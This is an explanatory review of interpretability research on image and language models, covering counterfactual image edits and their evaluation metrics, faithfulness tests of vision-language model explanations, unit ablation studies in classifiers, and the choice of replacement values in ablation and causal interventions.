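An adversarial perturbation is a faint pattern that people cannot see but that can change a classifier's answer. Cao and colleagues note that a search tends to find such patterns when it puts too much weight on closeness to the original photograph. A generator helps by keeping the image realistic, but Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that this isn't enough, because classifiers also respond erratically to some small changes between realistic images.

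To measure this, they train a copy of the classifier to imitate the original from different starting weights, and count how many of the flips also occur in the copy. One of their tests used a smile classifier and faces with an added copyright tag that was correlated with smiling:

| Method | Edits that flip the classifier | Flips that also occur in the copy | Reduction in errors after retraining |
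|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |

For the last column, a simulated user with perfect knowledge of the task used the edits to correct the training data, and the researchers retrained the classifier. Their own method, SCE, uses the gradient of a smoothed imitation of the classifier, which probably gives it an advantage in a test that uses another imitation. But the four methods rank in the same order in the retraining test, which doesn't depend on an imitation.

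An edit that changes the original network's answer but not the copy's still has a real effect on the original. But someone looking at the edited face may notice that the mouth has closed slightly and wrongly give this as the reason, when an invisible pattern changed the answer.

The generator can mislead viewers in other ways. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* that unnecessary changes to a picture lead people to think the classifier relies on the features that were changed. They also criticise DVCE, a method that also guides the edit with a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial perturbations. When the gradients of the two classifiers differ strongly, the edit mainly follows the second, so the picture may show what that classifier responds to instead of what the classifier being explained responds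 to.

Many recent generators first compress the photograph, and decompressing it can alter regions that should stay the same. CLEAR therefore copies the original pixels back everywhere outside an editable region, which it selects with Grad-CAM. For smiles, the region starts from the 5% of pixels that Grad-CAM rates highest. Lips, teeth and beard can still change together inside the region. If the classifier also relies on something that Grad-CAM misses, the edit will not show it.

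The search can still find features that a researcher would not think to test. For one smiling face, SCE removed the "smiling" prediction either by adding heavy make-up over the smile or by drawing a black outline around the face, which left the smile untouched. For "blond", it either darkened the hair or changed features that distinguish men from women. A test of hair colour alone would have missed the effect of those other features.

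### What the evaluation criteria measure

Evaluations of these methods usually measure validity, closeness and realism, as *DocVCE* (2025) does for edited images of documents. Validity is the share of edits that produce the target prediction, often reported with the classifier's average confidence in that prediction. Closeness is the distance between the original and the edited image, measured either pixel by pixel or in the activations of another network. Realism is how closely the statistics of a set of edited images match those of real ones. An edit could do well on all three measures and still change the prediction through a pattern that people can't see.

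The flip rate can mean different things. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses an external classifier to judge whether the target attribute has appeared, so its flip rate tests the editor more than the network under study. The paper also reports how often a face detector can no longer find a face in the edited image. The baseline had a flip rate of 99.84%, but the detector failed on 3.84% of its images, compared with 2.44% for the new method.

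To measure side effects on faces, researchers use another network to count how many attributes changed. On the task of adding or removing a smile, Zeng and colleagues report an average of 7.41 for the early method DiVE and 1.30 for CLEAR. Bender and colleagues instead compare the largest attribute change with the average size of the others:

sparsity = 1 − (average of the other changes) / (largest change)

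If the smile score changes by 4 and the other attributes change by an average of 1, the sparsity is 0.75. On the faces with copyright tags, sparsity was 0.04 for DiME and 0.73 for SCE. Such measures cover only the attributes on a list, here 40, and only as far as the second network recognises them. They also don't depend on which attribute changed most, so an edit meant to remove a smile would get a high score even if it altered only the hair.

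Fidelity is the criterion closest to the causal question, because it measures whether the edit reflects how the classifier generally behaves. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) combines fidelity with the flip rate. It excludes adversarial flips using a separately trained imitation of the classifier, then counts the remaining flips as a share of all inputs. A similar calculation would reduce DiME's 88.5% on the tagged faces to about 11%.

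Cao and colleagues object that if an edit stops as soon as the classifier outputs "6", the image may not look like a real 6. Their method can continue until it does, which makes the edited images more useful as new training data. But if the classifier labels a poorly formed 6 as "6", that image shows more accurately what was enough to change the output.

### Testing a model's stated reasons

Edits can also test the reasons a model gives for its answers. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) ask a vision-language model a question about a picture and then ask it to explain its answer. A language model picks out the visual details cited in the explanation and writes an instruction to change them. An image editor carries out the instruction, and the researchers ask the vision-language model the original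 question again.

A language model then judges whether the new answer fits the change and whether the new explanation reflects it. Each detail scores one if both conditions are met and zero otherwise, so a suitable change in the answer scores zero if the explanation still cites the old detail. On 120 pairs of pictures and questions, the average scores of five models ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

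The scores depend heavily on the language model that picks out the details and judges the answers. When Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the score for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.674 to 0.555. Changing the image editor had less effect: the score went from 0.674 to 0.657 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and from 0.555 to 0.584 with Qwen3-235B. These similar scores don't prove that either editor changed only the intended detail, since both could have altered the same unintended ones.

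The judge's prompt contains the editing instruction and the model's answers. If the judge receives only this text, it cannot check whether the editor followed the instruction, and a failed edit lowers the score of the model under test. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that edits may cause unintended changes and suggest limiting them to a marked region and measuring how similar the two images are.

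Some instructions may also include more than one change. The prompt requires a single change, but one of its worked examples turns a male firefighter into a woman and replaces the fire hose with a cello. A model that still answers "firefighter" would lose a point, even though the uniform alone may justify the answer. The hose could have contributed to the original answer without being necessary for it.

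## Silencing units in image classifiers

Editing a photograph can show that a property affects a classifier's prediction, but not which parts of the network produce the effect. To find those parts, researchers silence units in the network, usually by setting their activations to zero, and measure how much its accuracy drops. Two groups did this in 2018 and reached apparently opposite conclusions. One found that units that respond mainly to a single class are no more important than other units, and warned that studying them could be misleading. The other found that silencing one such unit can make a network much worse at recognising particular classes.

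### Selective units that seemed not to matter

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They calculated the class selectivity of each unit:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

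Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for bedrooms and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Selectivity is 1 for a unit that is active for only one class and 0 for a unit that is equally active for every class.

They then set each unit to zero in turn (setting it to its mean did more damage) and recorded the rise in the network's loss, a measure of its error over all the test images. On the digits, a unit's selectivity and the damage from silencing it had a rank correlation of only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so silencing the more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, silencing selective units did no more damage than silencing others.

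Other results supported the same conclusion. As units were silenced, networks that had memorised images with randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the correct labels. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, made networks more robust to silencing and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance. However, they measured selectivity only for classes, and acknowledged that their results might not apply to units that respond to a feature shared by several classes, such as wheels.

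### Counting the damage class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that an average over all classes can hide severe damage to a few. If A(k) is the network's accuracy on class k, and A(k, u) is its accuracy on that class with unit u silenced, then

class accuracy drop = A(k) − A(k, u)

overall accuracy drop = the mean of the class accuracy drops

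maximum class accuracy drop = the largest of the class accuracy drops

The overall drop is a simple mean because every class has the same number of test images.

The main example is a unit in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The unit is most active on beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". An overall drop of 0.2 points means that the changes across all 365 classes add up to a net loss of roughly 70 points, so these two classes account for about half of it.

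Silencing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 percentage points. Silencing any single unit in this layer lowered overall accuracy by no more than 1 point, but for over half of the units, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

The largest of 365 drops could be high partly by chance, since a 10-point drop is only 20 of a class's 200 test images. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new coordinate mixed all the units. They then set one coordinate to zero and rotated the activations back. The largest class drops were smaller than those from silencing actual units, so chance and general disturbance can't explain all the damage.

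They also tested whether a unit's selectivity for each class could predict which class its removal would harm most. A simple classifier, trained on units from three networks and tested on units from two others, chose the right class 38.08% of the time, compared with less than 1% for random guessing among 365 classes. A unit's activations therefore help considerably in predicting its effects, but most of the predictions were still wrong.

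### Why both results can hold

The number of classes explains part of the disagreement. If silencing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 23 points and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by 0.06 points with 365 classes but by 2.3 points with ten. Averaging can therefore hide a class-specific effect on Places or ImageNet, but much less easily on the digits or CIFAR-10. Morcos and colleagues found their negative correlation on CIFAR-10, so it needs another explanation.

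Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, attribute such results to comparing units from different layers. Units in later layers tend to be more selective, but silencing them often does less damage, perhaps because other units in the same layer carry the same information. Suppose two early units have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.3, and silencing each one lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points respectively, while two late units have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.8, and silencing each one lowers accuracy by 1 and 3 points. The more selective unit matters more within each layer, but the two most selective units of the four matter least. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

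To test this explanation, Amjad and colleagues trained 35 to 50 networks with different starting weights for each setting. They ranked the units by how informative their activations were about the class, then silenced more and more units from the top or the bottom of the ranking. When they ranked units from all layers together, silencing the least informative ones could do more damage than silencing units at random, because most of the least informative units were in the first layer and later layers depended on them. When they ranked each layer separately, silencing the most informative units generally did the most damage.

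But this can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result. Morcos and colleagues also examined each layer separately and found that the negative correlation came mostly from early layers, while later layers showed no relationship. Differences between the networks may account for the rest. Amjad and colleagues used only fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. Their results were also less clear with batch normalisation, which Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks.

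Even when researchers measure each class separately, selectivity predicts a unit's importance only weakly. In a review responding to Zhou and colleagues' results, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) put the correlation between selectivity and the change in accuracy on the worst-affected class at about −0.22. The sign is negative because Zhou and colleagues count a loss of accuracy as a negative change, so silencing more selective units tended to do more damage. But a correlation of this size leaves about 95% of the variation unexplained. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. The evidence therefore supports both Zhou and colleagues' claim that single units can matter a great deal for particular classes and Morcos and colleagues' claim that selectivity is a poor guide to which units matter.

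### Choosing a set of units to silence

A class usually depends on several units, so Zhou and colleagues also silenced sets of them. They chose each set with a greedy search, like the one for the bird photographs. At each step, they added the unit whose removal lowered the class's accuracy most. Retesting the remaining units after each removal can reveal a unit that matters only once another has been silenced.

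Silencing the top 5 units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and silencing the top 10 lowered it by more than 40. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference, so the drop depends on which units the researchers silence, not just how many. But Zhou and colleagues apparently chose the units and measured the drop on the same images. They may therefore have picked units that happened to matter for those images, which would exaggerate the drop.

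Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this problem by ranking units on the training images and measuring the effect of silencing them on separate validation images. They used a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene and silenced units among the 512 in its last convolutional layer. For each class, they ranked the units by how much damage silencing each one alone caused.

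The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. To measure how well the network recognised ski resorts, the researchers tested whether it could tell them from all other scenes, giving equal weight to both groups, so that guessing would score 50%. Silencing just those four units lowered the score from 81.4% to 64.0%, which removed over half of the network's advantage over guessing. They then silenced the 20 most important units, and in a separate test silenced the other 492:

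| Units silenced | Ski resorts against other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Silencing the 20 units tests whether they are necessary for recognising ski resorts. Without them, the network could hardly do so, although its accuracy over all classes barely changed. To test whether the 20 are sufficient, every other unit in the layer was silenced, and the network kept most of its ability to pick out ski resorts. The results were similar for the other classes. On average, silencing a class's 20 most important units lowered the network's score for that class to 53.0%, while silencing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

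The necessity result applies to the 20 units as a set, since some of them may contribute very little. The sufficiency result shows that these units are enough to separate ski resorts from other scenes fairly well, but not necessarily to choose "ski resort" correctly from 365 options. A score of 77.7% could mean, for example, that the reduced network recognised 80% of ski resorts but also labelled about a quarter of other scenes as ski resorts. Its accuracy over all classes was 2.1%, so it could no longer identify most scenes.

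Classes also share units. The lists of 20 units for each of 365 classes have 7,300 places for only 512 units, so a unit appears on about 14 lists on average. Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes also tended to match a concept that people can name. They measured the match by comparing the regions where a unit was most active with the regions that image-segmentation software labelled as, say, "snow". A snow detector can contribute to several winter scenes, each of which also depends on other units. A unit that contributes to many classes may not be highly selective for any of them, which helps to explain why class selectivity is a poor guide to importance.

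### Pairs that matter more than their parts

Silencing units one at a time can underestimate their importance if other units compensate. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studied a digit classifier that was right 94.6% of the time when intact. Its first hidden layer had only 20 units, few enough to test every unit and also pairs of units.

Silencing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points and left the network almost unable to recognise 1, 4, 7 and 9. Silencing unit 19 lowered it by 11.6 points, mostly through errors on the digit 1, and silencing unit 6 lowered it by only 1.4. Unit 19 was more selective than unit 12 and easier to interpret, but less important overall, which agrees with the findings of Morcos and colleagues. Its effect on a single digit was still clearly visible in the overall accuracy because there were only ten classes.

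When Meyes and colleagues silenced units 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified over half of the sixes that it had still recognised with either unit silenced alone. Silencing units one at a time would have missed most of this damage. Meyes and colleagues conclude that the two units represent the digit six redundantly.

Silencing two units together can reduce accuracy when silencing either one alone doesn't, even if the units carry different information. Suppose the score for "6" is 3 points ahead of the next digit's, and each unit contributes 2 points to this lead. Silencing either one leaves "6" ahead by 1 point, but silencing both puts it 1 point behind. The effects on the score add up, but the units appear redundant because accuracy changes only when a prediction flips. To distinguish additive effects from redundancy, researchers would have to measure the scores as well as the accuracy.

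Silencing can also improve a network's performance on some classes. Silencing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Silencing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on that digit by 5.16 points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 when each was silenced alone. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar effect in an audio model, where silencing 26 units specific to classical music and jazz improved recognition of country and pop. A unit that supports one class can cause the network to mistake inputs from another class for that class, so a drop in overall accuracy may combine losses in some classes with gains in others.

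Meyes and colleagues also silenced a quarter of the units in one layer of VGG-19, a larger convolutional network, and then retrained it. After a single pass through the training data, the share of images for which its top five guesses included the right class was within 1 percentage point of the original figure. They repeated the procedure until about 80% of the layer's units were gone, and the share was still less than 4 points below the original. The recovery shows that a trained network can depend on a unit that isn't necessary for the task. It doesn't show that the original network made no use of the silenced units, because retraining changed the weights and so produced a different network.

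### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested whether networks need selective units at all. They argue that silencing can't answer this, because it removes a unit from a network whose other weights developed with that unit present. Instead of silencing anything, they changed what the network was trained to minimise:

loss = classification loss − α · mean selectivity

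With α = 0, training proceeds as usual. A negative α penalizes selective units, and a positive α rewards them. Selectivity is averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers don't dominate the mean.

They trained 20 networks for each value of α. For a ResNet-18 on a reduced version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and only about 2 percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity always lowered accuracy, and at α = 5 the ResNet-18's accuracy was about 25%.

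The penalty could lower the selectivity of single units merely by spreading the same class information over combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combinations with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had not merely moved the selectivity from single units to combinations. But in the last two convolutional layers, the maximum was about the same at every penalty strength, so those layers may have kept their class information in combinations of units. This matters for the comparison with the earlier experiments, because the bed unit and the ski resort units were both in a last convolutional layer.

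Zhou and colleagues had seen a related effect when they used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. The network was 2% less accurate, but silencing any one unit in that layer reduced accuracy on individual classes much less than it did without dropout. Training can therefore determine whether recognizing a class depends heavily on a few units or slightly on many.

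Leavitt and Morcos show that image classifiers can do well with units that are much less selective than those they normally develop. This is compatible with the large class-specific drops that Zhou and colleagues measured, since an ordinary network may rely on selective units even if a differently trained one doesn't need them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that examining class selectivity in single units "may be a red herring" for understanding how networks function. That is a reasonable warning against treating selectivity as a general explanation of how networks classify images. It doesn't apply to the question of why one particular network confuses bedrooms with other rooms, because silencing the bed unit measures its effect in that network.

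### Larger groups in vision transformers and CLIP

Recent experiments on newer vision models have mostly silenced groups or combinations of units, and haven't measured how silencing one unit affects every class. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) looks for connected sets of units that together represent a concept. In vision transformers, silencing these sets lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while silencing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81. The contrast resembles what Zhou and colleagues found in AlexNet. The paper measures accuracy here instead of changes in class scores because transformers rescale their activations, which can shrink score changes even when the prediction is affected.

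*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) selects units that form a path through the layers. Like Bau and colleagues, it tests them both by intervening on them and by keeping them while removing others. The second test is stricter about sufficiency than keeping 20 units in one layer and leaving every other layer intact, because the path runs through the whole network.

Researchers may have to silence far more units in one part of a model than in another to get a similar effect. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) examines InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images. Its vision encoder passes information to the language model through a smaller module called the Q-Former. For the object "dog", silencing 70 of the Q-Former's 9,216 units (0.76%) reduced a measure of how well the output matched the image from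 31.44 to 21.90. A similar reduction required silencing 20,000 of the vision encoder's 239,616 units (8.35%). This may be because the visual information has to pass through the Q-Former's relatively few units, while the encoder has many more that could compensate for one another.

Two papers study versions of CLIP that process images with a convolutional ResNet ending in an attention layer. The parts of this layer, called heads, combine information from different regions of the image. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) replaces the contributions of unit-head pairs with their means, and finds that a small set of pairs contributes very strongly to the output. A unit's effect can therefore depend on which head processes its output, so silencing the whole unit may combine several effects.

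*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) instead removes directions in the activations that correspond to concepts. Each direction may involve many units. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, removing the most influential concept changed 5.9% of the predictions, and removing the top ten changed 16.9%. Some of the predictions that didn't change may still have depended on the removed concepts but had enough other evidence to stay the same, as with the pairs of units in the digit classifier.

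## What to put in place of a silenced component

A silenced unit still needs an activation value, because the next layer takes that value as input. Most of the experiments on image classifiers set it to zero. The replacement value can itself create the effect that the researchers measure.

Suppose a unit's activation A is 4 for half of the inputs and 6 for the other half, and the next layer computes

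output = 10 × ReLU(4 − A)

where ReLU, a common function in neural networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Both 4 and 6 give an output of 0, so the unit makes no difference on natural data. Replacing its activation with the mean, 5, also gives 0. But replacing it with zero gives 40, so a researcher who silenced the unit this way would report a large effect that the unit never has.

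The mean can mislead in the same way. If the next layer instead computes 10 × ReLU(1 − |A − 5|), its output is still 0 for the natural activations and for zero, but it is 10 for the mean activation of 5. No input gives this unit an activation of 5, so the output there didn't affect the training loss and need not be sensible.

### Four replacement values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare four main ways to silence a component. The last two columns apply them to the first example above:

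| Method | Replacement value | Value in the example | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 | 40 |
| Mean ablation | The component's mean activation | 5 | 0 |
| Resample ablation | Its activation for another input, drawn at random | 4 or 6 | 0 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that changes the model's outputs least on average | Any value from 4 up | 0 |

All four replacements remove all the information the component could pass to later layers about the current input, because they don't depend on that input. Swapping in the component's value from a carefully matched input removes less, because it keeps information about whatever the two inputs have in common.

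Zero is the right choice for some purposes. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. Setting a component's output to zero is therefore the same as deleting it, while using the mean is the same as replacing it with a fixed vector, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. They use both methods to shrink language models. Anyone deleting the unit in the example would need to know that the output would jump to 40. But the jump comes from losing an activation that is always at least 4, not from losing information about the input.

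*Causal scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling instead of using zeros or means. It describes a hypothetical model that predicts a number and happens to guess higher when one module's activation is set to its mean, a value that no input produces. The module is irrelevant on the inputs under study, but mean ablation raises the model's guesses on them. This makes the module look useful if the guesses were usually too high, because they get worse, and harmful if they were usually too low, because they improve. Resampling avoids both errors because every replacement is an activation that the module produces for some input.

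### Losing information and receiving misleading information

A natural activation can still mislead later layers when it comes from the wrong input. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a prediction. In deletion, later layers lose information about the input. In spoofing, the replacement gives them false information, either by making them process the input as a different one or by creating a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

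Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a model that relies on a single component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 50%. They measure damage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the new probabilities match the original ones and grows as they move apart. For the 50% prediction, the damage is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead receives its activation for the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 100% and the damage is infinite. The model has lost the same information in both cases, so the extra damage comes entirely from spoofing.

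Resampling would cause this kind of error in about half of the trials. The output of 40 in the first example is also due to spoofing, since the next layer never receives a zero on natural data. Swapping a cormorant's cell into an auklet's feature map can cause a similar problem.

### Finding the least damaging constant

Optimal ablation tries to keep spoofing to a minimum. For a constant a, let

damage(a) = E[L(output with the activation set to a, ordinary output)]

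where L is the divergence and E is the mean over the task's inputs. The method uses the constant a\* with the lowest damage. No formula gives this constant directly, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean activation and improve it step by step with gradient descent. The search can stop short of the best constant, in which case the measured damage is slightly too high.

No method that removes all information about the input does less damage on average than the best constant. Zero and the mean are two possible values of a, so neither can do less damage than the best value. Resampling uses many values, and its damage is the average of damage(a) over them. If it draws equally from three values with damages of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, its damage is 0.4, while the best constant does no more than 0.1.

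Li and Janson conclude that any damage above this minimum must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant removes just as much information. The minimum may also include some spoofing, since a component that always sends a strong, specific signal may have no neutral value.

### How the four methods compare on a language model

Li and Janson tested the methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". They silenced each of the model's 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and each of its 12 MLP blocks, which process every token separately. They also tried a matched swap, replacing a component's activation with the one it had on the same prompt with different names.

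| Replacement | Mean damage | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's, for the median component | Rank correlation with the matched swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched swap | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

According to Li and Janson's argument, spoofing accounts for at least 89% of the damage from zero-ablating the median component. Zero ablation also produces a quite different ranking of the components from the matched swap. Resampling did more damage than mean ablation here, perhaps because the prompts had different sentence structures, so an activation from another prompt often came from an unrelated word.

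Optimal ablation and the matched swap rank components similarly, as their high correlation shows, but this doesn't establish that either ranking is correct. The two methods give nearly the same damage for the median component, yet the mean damage from optimal ablation is only about an eighth of that from the swap, so their results must differ greatly for some of the components with large effects.

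The differences are also large when researchers silence most of the model at once. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components. Li and Janson searched for circuits, meaning small sets of connections that can perform the task with all the others silenced. When they kept only the best 1,000-connection circuit for each method, optimal ablation did 32% less damage than matched swaps, 62% less than mean ablation and 88% less than resampling.

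The replacement can also change where a fact seems to be stored. In a larger model, GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson removed the subject from prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored the original activations in a few layers and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. When they removed the subject by adding random noise, as earlier work had done, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%. When they used an optimised constant instead, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant.

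The constant therefore locates the effect more sharply. Part of the higher peak may come from the training, which rewarded constants that let a restored activation recover the answer, but the training can't explain the lower values in the middle layers.

### When a component looks less important than it is

Choosing the least damaging constant may also hide a component's importance. *Causal scrubbing* describes a model with three modules, trained with dropout, that normally uses modules 1 and 2. When dropout switches off module 2, the model uses module 3 instead and does almost as well. Setting module 2 to zero also activates this backup, so module 2 looks irrelevant even though the model normally relies on it. A search for the least damaging constant would therefore favour zero. Resampling gives module 2 a misleading activation without activating the backup, so the model does much worse.

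Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done without the component, which here is almost as well as with it. That doesn't show whether the model normally uses the component. A large effect under optimal ablation is therefore good evidence that a component matters, but a small effect is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring out mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to have many of these for a complex task, since the redundancy would waste capacity. This argument is less convincing for models trained with dropout, because Li and Janson expect such models to spread the same computation over many components.

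Another concern applies mainly to circuits, where researchers silence thousands of connections and train many constants together on the same task. The constants can't contain information about a particular prompt, but they can still push the model towards the task in general, for example by making names more likely. A mean taken over the task's prompts can do this too. Li and Janson limit the problem by training one constant per component instead of one per connection, partly because separate constants might give the model extra computing capacity.

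They also compared automatically found circuits with two that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, one for the task with names and one for completing sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Under optimal ablation, the best automatically found circuits of the same size did 29% and 42% less damage than the manual ones. Under the other methods, smaller automatically found circuits did 70% to 85% less damage. This suggests that the other methods make the manual circuits look worse than they are, if those circuits really contain the main mechanisms, which nobody has an independent way to confirm.

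### Combinations that no input produces

Even a well-chosen constant usually gives the layer a combination of activations that no input would produce. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer almost determine each neuron's activation, so changing one neuron alone nearly always takes the layer off-distribution.

Swapping can also produce a combination of activations unlike those from real inputs, even though each value comes from a real input. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a layer of two units whose activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Replacing the first coordinate of (0, 1) with that of (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre.

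They prove that some swap of this kind leaves the natural region unless the region contains every combination of the units' natural values. A region without holes or dents meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Units in a trained network tend to vary together, so their activations are unlikely to fill such a box.

Grant and colleagues also measured the problem for three kinds of intervention on language models. The first adds the difference between two average activations. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes activations as combinations of a few features. The third swaps part of an activation along directions chosen by a training procedure. For each, they calculated how far the altered activations would have to move, on average, to match the natural ones. In all three cases,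 this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

This shows that common methods can produce off-distribution activations even when the model's behaviour changes as intended. It doesn't show what share of published interventions do so, or that those studies' conclusions are wrong.

### Changes that later layers ignore

Some off-distribution activations are harmless because they don't change what later layers compute. If the next layer uses only the sum of two units, changing their activations from (2, 2) to (5, −1) doesn't change the layer's output, even if no input produces the second pair. The change, (3, −3), lies in the null space of the next layer's weights.

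Grant and colleagues extend this idea to any change that leaves the final output the same for all the inputs of interest. For example, later layers may depend only on an activation's sign. Replacing 3 with 0.2 could then create a new combination of activations without affecting the prediction. The mean of 5 in the first example is harmless for the same reason, although no input produces it.

Whether a change is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Changing two units' values from (2, 2) to (5, −1) doesn't affect a claim about their sum, but it would affect a claim about how much each unit contributes to it.

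### Waking a dormant pathway

An off-distribution activation can also switch on a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. The prediction may then change as the researcher expected, but for a different reason. Grant and colleagues build a small network in which three hidden units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. They take two inputs from class A and two from class B, and add the difference between the average activations of the two classes to each B input:

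| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First from class A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second from class A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either from class B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First from class B, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second from class B, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B inputs now count as class A, but the whole score for the first one comes from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. The experiment may therefore not have found the direction that the network uses to recognise class A.

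Grant and colleagues report that the effect disappears when they move the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. They take this as confirmation that the dormant unit caused the effect. But the nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two A inputs, and the network also gives that midpoint a score of 0. An average of natural activations from one class can therefore be off-distribution, and the network may not classify it as a member of that class.

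A dormant unit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a third class, C, gets a score equal to unit 3 plus a context value minus 1. For the first altered B input, classes A and B both score 0.25, and the network breaks the tie in favour of A. With a context value of 0.5, class C scores 0 and the intervention looks successful, but with a value of 0.9, class C scores 0.4 and wins. On the natural inputs, class C would need a context value above 1.25 to win.

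A researcher who tested only contexts with low values would miss this. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far each intervention moves activations outside the null space, though nobody can test every context.

### Training swaps to stay close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues also try to prevent the problem in swaps that use learned directions. The usual training chooses directions so that a swap changes the model's answer as predicted, while the model's own weights stay fixed. They add a term that compares the swapped activation h with a target t:

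extra loss = ½ · (distance between h and t)² − ½ · (cosine similarity of h and t)

The target t comes from natural inputs that already have the properties the swap should produce. For example, if a swap should combine the colour of one input with the shape of another, t could be the average activation for inputs with that colour and shape. The cosine similarity is 1 when h and t point in the same direction. A weight on the extra loss sets how much it counts relative to getting the right answer.

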